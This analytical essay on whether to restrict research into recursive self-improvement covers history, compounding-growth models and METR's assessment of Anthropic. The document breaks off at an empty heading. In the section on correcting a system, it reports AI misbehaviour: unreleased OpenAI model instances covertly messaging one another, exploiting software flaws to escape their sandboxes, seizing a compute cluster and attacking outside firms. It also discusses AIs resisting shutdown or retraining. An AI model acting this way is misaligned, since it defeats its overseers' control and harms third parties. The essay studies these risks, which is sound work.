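# Restricting research into self-improving AI: the arguments and the instruments

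## What a self-improving machine is and what restricting research means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves AI systems, and the improved systems then make further improvements. Mathematicians and computer scientists have argued about the idea since about 1960, for most of that time as speculation. By 2026 the leading AI companies were using their own systems for much of the work of building new ones, and it had become a practical question whether governments, universities or the companies themselves should limit this research, and by what rules. The proposals range from committees that approve projects one at a time to treaties that would forbid whole lines of work. Most have a precedent in another science, such as nuclear physics or the study of dangerous viruses.

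Machines that "learn" are different from machines that "improve themselves", though people on all sides of the dispute talk about them as if they were the same. An old checkers program shows why they differ.

### A program that learned checkers

In 1959 the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who had programmed it, after eight or ten hours of machine play. The program chose its moves by looking several moves ahead and giving each position it reached a score. Leaving aside the count of pieces, which Samuel handled separately, the score was a weighted sum:

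score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each term t measured one feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Each weight w set how much that feature counted, and whether it counted for or against. Samuel supplied 38 terms. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve.

The program learned by changing the weights. At each turn it compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with a new score based on looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight. This works even with a crude formula, because the further ahead a program looks, the less the quality of the formula matters. After every move, the program gave a mark to the term that had tracked these corrections worst. A term with eight marks moved to the bottom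 of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it.

Samuel had two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha adjusted its formula as it played, while Beta kept one formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a rough way to move it off a formula that small adjustments could no longer improve.

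So the program got better at checkers, but its method of learning did not improve. Samuel set the goal, and he noted that if the sign of the piece count were reversed, the program would learn to play give-away checkers better and better. He also wrote the list of terms. He wanted the program to generate its own, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

Samuel made every improvement to the learning procedure himself. Early versions swung back and forth because they compared new scores with scores from outdated weights, so he had the program recompute the old score after every correction. He brought in Alpha and Beta because a single program that learned from both sides of the board had mostly failed. More play could improve the program's checkers, but it would not have led the program to either repair, because skill at checkers doesn't help in designing a learning procedure.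 RSI needs a system that can improve how well AI systems learn, including the systems that will make the next round of changes.

### Wiener, Samuel and Good

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) took the checkers programs as evidence that people do not fully control the learning machines they make. He worried mainly that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, making human criticism too late to be useful. He closed by doubting that people always benefit from putting new powers to use faster.

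Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have belong to its programmer or follow from the programmer's rules (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two decades later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, although by then he expected computers to take on many tasks that Wiener had thought they could not do.

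Wiener and Samuel were closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Wiener granted that the list of factors in a checkers program might be rigid, and Samuel had reported that the program calculated its own weights. Samuel's answer is good for a machine whose goal, terms and learning procedure all come from a person, but it weakens with each of these that a machine takes over. Wiener had some sense of this. He ranked machines by level, with fixed policies at the bottom and policies that improve through learning one level up, and he saw no definite limit to the number of levels engineers might add.

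I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

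Good favoured building the machine soon, although that proviso makes the passage easy to read as a warning. The abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it.

### What AI systems now do in AI research

A modern AI model is essentially a set of numerical weights that training adjusts. It has billions of them, while Samuel's program had sixteen. Developing a model also involves writing the learning program, thinking of changes to it and testing whether they help. Samuel did this work himself, but AI systems now do a good deal of it.

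Code is the clearest example. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note that several leading laboratories say AI generates most of their new code.

AI systems also run experiments. In a typical AI experiment, researchers train a model with one thing changed and compare its test results with those of an unchanged model. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools and takes many steps without waiting for instructions, can write the change, start the run, look at the result and choose what to try next. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system, A-Evolve-Training, that went through four rounds of this on a language model with 30 billion weights, trying different training techniques and using the results to adjust later experiments. The model improved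 modestly on standard tests.

Models also write text, problems and worked solutions ("synthetic data") on which developers train later models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026) in a personal capacity, says that synthetic data, software engineering, experiment design and analysis make up much of what people mean by AI research and development. Anthropic now uses AI for all of these. The testing organisation METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

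Agents that do this work need access to a laboratory's code, data and models, as a trusted employee does. Sarma and colleagues already treat this access as a security problem, because an attacker who took over a research agent could subtly influence the systems it helps build.

### Assisted and autonomous self-improvement

In assisted self-improvement, AI is one input to research that people still direct. In autonomous self-improvement, AI plans and carries out the development of its successor with little or no human direction. Ball calls these weak and strong recursion. His historical examples of weak recursion are smiths using iron tools to make more iron and railways carrying the materials for more railways. As far as he knows, no technology has ever achieved strong recursion.

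He finds ample evidence of assisted self-improvement in the companies' disclosures, but almost none of autonomous self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues largely agree, finding that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. But they add that no company systematically reports how much of its research it has automated or how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments. Outsiders can therefore say little more than that nobody has publicly shown autonomous self-improvement.

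Hyperdimensional distinguishes the two by who specifies the tasks. This settles the easy cases but helps less when a manager sets a broad aim, an agent breaks it into two hundred experiments, and the manager approves the summary. Researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale in a preprint that, Live Science reports, has not yet been peer reviewed. People lead the work at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system finds its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them, and near the top it improves its own way of improving. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, concludes from this that responsibility would pass to machines gradually, and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

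Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, does not think the top of the scale is reachable. He told Live Science that the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He argued that a system would have to enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He also pointed out that programs which refine their performance through feedback have existed for decades. Samuel's program is an example. But Bentley's objection is to full autonomy, so it has little bearing on assisted self-improvement, which is already routine.

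Choosing which of the two to restrict is awkward. A rule against autonomous self-improvement would forbid something no company admits to doing, and it may be hard to tell where autonomous self-improvement begins. The daily work of every large AI company would be covered by a rule against assisted self-improvement, and Ball, for one, opposes going that far.

### Which research a rule could cover

A rule might cover only part of AI research, such as work on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, so lawmakers often use training compute as a proxy, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and imposes extra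 duties.

A rule might also restrict capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, but exempt safety research, which aims to keep them reliable and under human control. The two overlap. Hyperdimensional cites interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Both can make systems safer and more capable. An inspector who sees only the code may be unable to tell which purpose a project serves.

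Much AI research is also dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A system that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner fix them or an intruder exploit them.

### Where a rule can act

Whatever research it covers, a rule has to take hold somewhere. There are roughly six places:

- Who may do the work. United States law bars people with serious criminal convictions from possessing the pathogens and toxins on a federal list.
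- Which questions researchers may study. Britain made the reproductive cloning of humans a crime in 2001.
- Which inputs they may use. A government could require a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute.
- What they may publish. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave key details out of their papers on a bird flu virus that they had made transmissible between ferrets.
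- What may cross a border. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a conversation in a Boston laboratory can require a licence.
- How fast results may go into use. Under a waiting period, a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones until a fixed time had passed.

Some instruments can restrict research at several of these points at once. A review board is a committee that must approve a research project before it starts or receives funding, and it can object to the project's question, people or materials. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of work until a set date or until a condition is met. It can stop a whole line of inquiry or only the largest training runs.

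All of these differ from a limit on products because they apply before anyone knows what the research will yield. A medicines regulator can examine a particular drug and its trial results, but a committee reviewing a research proposal has to judge by the topic, the people and the equipment. Samuel could not have told such a committee in advance what his checkers program would need, since by his own account he found some of its terms more or less by accident. Limits on research will therefore stop some work that would have been harmless or useful, and allow some whose danger nobody foresaw.

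A rule that takes effect when an AI model is sold does not cover a company's internal use of its models. A company can use a new model to help develop the next one months before it sells either of them, or without ever selling them.

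## The argument that self-improvement could outrun human control

The main argument for restricting research into self-improving AI has four premises: AI systems can do AI research, each gain in their ability makes the next gain come sooner, people check AI systems at human speed, and people may be unable to correct a system once it is out of control. If all four hold, a company could go from a system it understands to one it cannot control in less time than it needs to notice the change and agree on a response. Restrictions would then have to be in place before the process became fast.

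The first three premises of this argument could come true while people still direct the research, although the argument is usually made about autonomous self-improvement. Most of the evidence for these premises comes from companies where people still direct the research.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Fist and Khan, who work on AI policy at the Institute for Progress, divide AI research into two skills. Software engineering is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste is judging which experiments are worth running.

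The evidence is better for engineering. In a long-running Anthropic test of making model training faster, the company's models now clearly beat people given the same fixed amount of time. For taste, Fist and Khan cite a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the people by 23 per cent. The gap is big, but two people are a very small comparison group, and someone had already picked the problem.

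In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did this from one general prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried several changes and had some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that had trained it. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, though his test doesn't show that it can find radically new ideas. He adds that a company could give such a system much more computing power, so a few good algorithmic improvements might be enough for it to train a model stronger than itself.

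Anthropic's researchers mostly use their models as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So far, then, the first premise holds only for assisted self-improvement.

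### A simple model of compounding

Whether the gains compound depends on a race between two effects. Better AI speeds up research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A short formula captures both. Let A be the capability of AI systems at research, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into them so far:

A = R^r

The exponent r determines how much a given increase in effort raises capability. If r = 2, doubling the total effort multiplies capability by four, while if r = 0.5, it raises capability by only about 41 per cent.

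If AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI doing the work is twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the successive doublings take this many months:

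| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

If r is below 1, progress can slow down even when AI does all of its own research. Above 1, progress speeds up without limit. With r = 2, the doubling times add up to about 41 months, at which point the formula gives infinite capability. That is impossible, so something the formula leaves out must stop the process first.

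The formula's most important omission is limited computing power. If AI systems produce ten times as many ideas but the company has no more chips for experiments, most of the ideas have to wait to be tested. Suppose effort therefore grows only with the square root of A. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 2, that factor is exactly 1, and the acceleration disappears. The formula also leaves out human researchers and the months it takes to train a new model, and it treats r as a constant, although r could fall as a method of building AI nears its limits.

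Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a fuller model with several of these in it. Its central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effect dies away. The simple formula above is the case where a = 1, χ = 1 and σ = 1/r, which makes the reproduction number equal to r. If bottlenecks reduce χ to 0.5, r has to exceed 2 for improvements to compound.

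In the basic version of Burtsev's model, spending more money or adding more researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change which side of the threshold the system is on. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the loop sustains itself. Under his equations, the loop could also become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress speed up.

The time it takes to build a new model also limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much effort the company adds. As the improvements available from a research approach run out, σ rises and the amplification ends, at least until somebody finds a new approach.

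Burtsev also considers several companies linked to one another. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, but if improvements at each feed into the other with a strength of 0.4, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. A regulator who examined each company separately would find no self-sustaining loop at either.

Burtsev reports that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. The agreement makes the form of the condition more credible, but it is still unclear whether the industry has met it because, as Burtsev notes, current tests of AI systems do not show how much an improvement in one model raises the productivity of the research that follows. His own scenarios use illustrative numbers, and he does not offer them as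 forecasts.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The closest look at the loop by anyone outside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay it.

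METR judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

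METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, guessing about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

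METR itself lists many of the measurement's weak points. Depending on how it analysed the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look larger than it was, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani add that the acceleration may not extend beyond tasks a computer can grade to "messy" work that is hard to define. That matters here because much of the judgement in research is messy work.

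A harder problem is that almost nobody can check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks. That is a fair reason to withhold those details, but it leaves the public with METR's judgement and little of the evidence behind it.

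Computing power is also where the simple model is weakest. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training. Hyperdimensional counters that companies also use compute to run their models, including the AI that does Anthropic's coding, experiment design and analysis, and that every leading company has expanded this compute enormously since the baseline period. If so, part of the apparent speed-up in research comes from companies spending more on AI labour. The gains would still be real, but they could continue only as long as the spending did.

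METR's figure also compares just two periods, and the second premise needs more than one increase in speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models that METR saw rule this reading out. Those models raise the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic document. But a handful of models over a few months is little evidence for telling a lasting acceleration from a second jump. Fist and Khan also note that the research group Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

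The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, and AI probably caused a large part of it. But METR's published evidence isn't enough to determine whether the self-improvement loop now sustains itself.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic publishes more about its use of AI in research than most companies do, and its figures vary widely. In informal Slack polls, employees using its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because individual productivity differs from the company's overall productivity.

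Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) estimated the effect on research as a whole, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. All the standard economic models it tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. In one of them, the Cobb–Douglas formula, research output rises by less than the amount of code. If coding was half the job, eight times the code gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times the output. If AI writes longer code than people do, the true figure is lower.

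These figures are 12 for how productive people feel, 8 for code, and about 2 for the improvement of the models. They cover different periods and measure different things, so they can't be treated as stages of one calculation. But they are consistent with the idea that much of the gain is lost before it reaches the next model, which is what Burtsev's χ describes.

Experiments have the opposite bias from polls. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials with software developers probably understated the benefit of AI, because the data omitted both the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most and many of the most active users.

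Measurement matters because Anthropic has tied some of its safety commitments to it. Its policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

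In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it might imminently meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

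Even with a numerical threshold, it was unclear for months whether the company had passed it. OpenAI has a public goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress. This gives outsiders less to check than a numerical threshold would.

*When AI Builds Itself* also argues, in a passage that Conitzer quotes, that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows. Such bottlenecks would limit how fast most people felt the change, which is a good reason to doubt that society would change overnight. They are less reassuring about control, because any loss of control would happen inside a laboratory, where those bottlenecks don't apply. The essay itself encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

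### Oversight at human speed

In the simple model with r = 2, the first doubling takes a year and the fifth takes three months. A three-month safety review would therefore take up a quarter of the first doubling and all of the fifth. If the review began with the fifth doubling, the AI system under review would be half as capable as the newest one by the time it ended.

METR's own study illustrates the problem at the current pace of AI development. The study took 11 weeks, and in roughly the same period, going by the dates in the Indian Express, Anthropic completed training runs for two more unreleased models.

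One objection to the premise is that development can wait for the reviewers. Nothing in the technology forces a company to start the next training run before it has understood the last model. Slow human review becomes dangerous when competition or impatience keeps a company from waiting, and rules that would make it wait are one of the main proposals for slowing self-improvement.

People can also use AI to help with the checking. Ball points out that every leading company's safety strategy already relies on AI to monitor other AI systems. Conitzer doubts that this can replace human judgement. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple programs in a field they know well, people will find it even harder to challenge a superhuman system's argument that its still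 more capable successor is safe.

He also doesn't think companies can escape the problem by handing alignment research over to AI. If people fully automate that work, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get it right without help. His argument is strong against full automation but much weaker against using AI to find problems that people then examine.

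For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers first asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, then how companies would deploy such systems and how others should respond. They finished with questions about risks, remedies and "red lines", which are limits that should trigger a major response if crossed.

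Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public sight. In 12 interviews, the reason given was competition, because selling such a system would help rivals catch up. In ten, it was scarce computing power, because chips that serve customers can't also do research. Ten interviews also included the counterargument that companies depend on investors and revenue, so they cannot hold back their best products.

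The participants disagreed about the second premise. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see the newest systems, but they also work among people who expect those systems to transform the world, so it's hard to know whose view deserves more weight. The participants were also divided on red lines, although nearly all favoured more transparency.

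The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The authors invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The reasons participants gave for secrecy are more useful, because they don't depend on how representative the group was.

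### Whether people could correct a system that got loose

The last premise is the least certain. Its usual defence starts from the idea that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would be less likely to achieve it if someone switched the system off. A sufficiently capable system would then have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if nobody had trained it to value its own survival. If the system was also helping to build its successor, any flaws it had might be passed on.

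The defence assumes a system that pursues a goal consistently over a long time and understands its own situation well enough to act on it. It also assumes that a capable system could get around human control. There is now some evidence on this second assumption.

In July 2026, instances of unreleased OpenAI models escaped the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fist and Khan describe how this happened. The instances were supposed to be separate, but they found ways to message each other. They then discovered flaws in software libraries they could all access, and shared methods for exploiting them. This allowed them to escape their sandboxes and take control of an OpenAI computing cluster. From there they set up a swarm of agents with internet access, which carried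 out the attacks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

This is strong evidence that containment can fail at a leading company with current models. Each instance was in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes failed because the instances pooled what they found. The instances also gained control of a large computing cluster, the main resource a system would need to train another model.

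But the break-in shows nothing about self-improvement. In Fist and Khan's account, no agent trained a successor or made itself more capable, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still be mediocre at designing better AI. The escape also doesn't show that people could not have shut the models down or retrained them. Fist and Khan connect the incident to RSI by raising the possibility that models that behave like this, if put in charge of building their successors, could weaken the safeguards on the next generation. If one accepts that, it is a strong reason to keep such models away from the work, but a weaker reason to stop the work altogether.

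### Salib's argument that AI would not want to improve itself

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since more ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. When he writes that an AI would "fear" something, he means that it would act as if it did.

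His example is an AI that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a better version of itself. If it gives the new system a different goal, the two will compete for resources. If it copies its own goal, they may still compete, because each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself.

The AI could avoid this by having both systems pursue the same score. Salib answers that training often instils a goal slightly different from the one the designers wrote down. He cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would make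 more paper clips but still fail by the first system's standards.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. In three of them, alignment comes early enough that the AI improves itself without pausing, and he rates those as highly dangerous to people. He thinks the most likely order is recognising the danger, then self-improvement, then alignment, because he expects easier problems to be solved first. That order would produce a long pause. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to AI systems. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist an arms race better than people can.

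If alignment is as hard as the people worried about RSI say, it should be hard for an AI too. This argument exposes an assumption that many accounts of RSI never defend.

Salib's argument covers systems that choose for themselves whether to create a successor. But in self-improvement as it now happens at Anthropic, people decide to build the next model and current models help them. A model that refused to help would be a poor product, and its developers would try to train the refusal away. The argument therefore offers almost no reassurance about assisted self-improvement.

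Salib's argument also needs an AI with lasting goals of its own that a successor might frustrate. A system that only carries out the task in front of it has no such goals to protect. Today's models can explain the danger of a misaligned successor, yet they still help to build successors. This suggests that recognising the danger in the abstract is not enough to produce the pause he predicts, though Salib could reply that today's models lack stable goals or a real grasp of their own position.

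Even where his reasoning works, the pause would end when the AI learned to align a successor with its own goals, which may differ from its builders' goals. An AI with reason to block its replacement would have the same reason to stop people from retraining it or switching it off.

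## The arguments from free inquiry and lost benefits

Even if self-improving AI is dangerous, it could still be wrong to stop people from working on it. Opponents of restriction argue that people should be free to inquire, and that slower progress would lead to deaths. The dispute over free inquiry is the older one. In 1976, two prominent computer scientists were already arguing over whether some AI research should never be done.

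### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, in the 1960s. He was shocked by how much people read into it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that computers should not do certain things even if they can, and that researchers should refuse to work on some of them.

He said, as quoted by Stephen Downes, that researchers should reject two kinds of work. The first is work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. The second is work that plainly has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", such as automatic speech recognition.

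Weizenbaum (1976) objected to computer therapy however intelligent computers might become. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, he pointed out that his book sets no limit on their intelligence. He feared that patients of a computer therapist would learn to see themselves as objects. He thought that relieving their symptoms would not justify this harm, and noted that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders.

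John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, thought this kind of reasoning would stop far too much research. In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) wrote that the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked for a definition of "obscene" research that would let a graduate student in AI know whether he was guilty of it. He also thought the technology assessment movement was trying to gain a power of approval over scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He considered work on the computer therapist premature, but asked what would be immoral about it if researchers took the precautions customary in medicine.

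McCarthy's demand for a definition was fair, and Weizenbaum's disgust test doesn't provide one. Surgeons now implant electrodes that let paralysed people control a computer by thought, and researchers developed the technology partly through the kind of animal experiment that disgusted Weizenbaum.

The test of side effects is better but still very broad. Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport will have effects nobody can foresee. Speech recognition supports his objection. It now helps governments search recorded calls, much as Weizenbaum predicted, but it also captions video for deaf people. The side effect alone doesn't make the research a mistake.

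Irreversible effects, such as an AI system that people could no longer correct, are rarer than unforeseen ones. A test limited to irreversible harm might therefore cover autonomous self-improvement but not most of computer science. But its supporters would have to give reasons. Weizenbaum wondered why anyone should need to explain a refusal to treat life as an object. Buchanan answered that the public and legislators cannot make informed decisions unless scientists explain why they halt or continue research.

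Weizenbaum also admitted that his judgements had moral force only for himself. This makes his position easy to respect but of little use as a policy, because researchers who judge differently will carry on with the research.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted limits on research that would apply to everyone. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within decades. In April 2000 *Wired* published Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industrial effort, but Joy thought small groups could use these newer technologies with little more than knowledge. He also thought their products might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. He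 concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous of these technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

Kurzweil took the dangers seriously too. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he replied that broad relinquishment would deprive people of the cures these technologies could bring, drive the work underground, and require a totalitarian state to enforce it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would give up only specific things, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He trusted defences to handle the remaining dangers, and gave the example of the computer virus, a self-copying program that defenders have mostly contained.

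Defenders got good at stopping computer viruses because they could learn from thousands of outbreaks, very few of which killed anyone. This approach works less well if the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover, and Kurzweil acknowledged that biological and nanotechnological threats would be deadlier than software threats.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed that people should relinquish some technology but disagreed about how much. For AI, the closest match to Kurzweil's self-copying machine would be a system that develops its own successor without people. Such a system is harder to define than a self-copying machine, because nobody has found a clear point at which assisted self-improvement becomes autonomous. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with human-level AI, lists regulation, but not relinquishment, among the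 most promising for the medium term.

### Three defences of open research

One defence treats inquiry as a right. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives thought and discussion nearly complete protection but lets society restrain actions that harm others. On that view, anyone may think and argue about self-improving machines and, in most cases, publish work on them. Training a frontier model is harder to protect on these grounds, because it uses a large data centre to make something that can act in the world, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did.

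Medicine limits the right to inquire when other people bear the risk. Scientists may ask any question about the human body, but they may not experiment on people without their consent. Nobody can ask eight billion people to consent to an AI experiment, so the nearest substitute is a decision by governments that answer to them. The right to inquire does not override such a decision, but it does put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict the work.

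Another defence is that open research is the best way to find errors. Outside critics may see a flaw that a company's own staff missed. This is a strong argument for publishing safety results and letting outsiders test models. But it gives little support to research that companies conduct in secret, such as the work at Anthropic for which METR could publish only a redacted account. It also depends on someone finding the error in time, which Wiener doubted in 1960.

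The remaining defence is that nobody can tell in advance which results will matter. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In the 1970s cryptographers used number theory to build codes that now protect bank payments and military messages. A committee assessing the subject in 1940 might have refused to fund it as useless, but would not have banned it as dangerous.

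Research results are hard to predict, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who picks topics by their expected results. It is a weaker argument against a limit on inputs, such as a cap on training compute, because a regulator can enforce a cap without predicting any result. When research could harm people who never agreed to the risk, uncertainty about the outcome is hardly a reason to go ahead.

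People who would die for lack of a cure did not consent to a restriction either. Appeals to consent therefore can't settle the matter until someone has estimated how much harm a delay would do.

### What a year of delay costs

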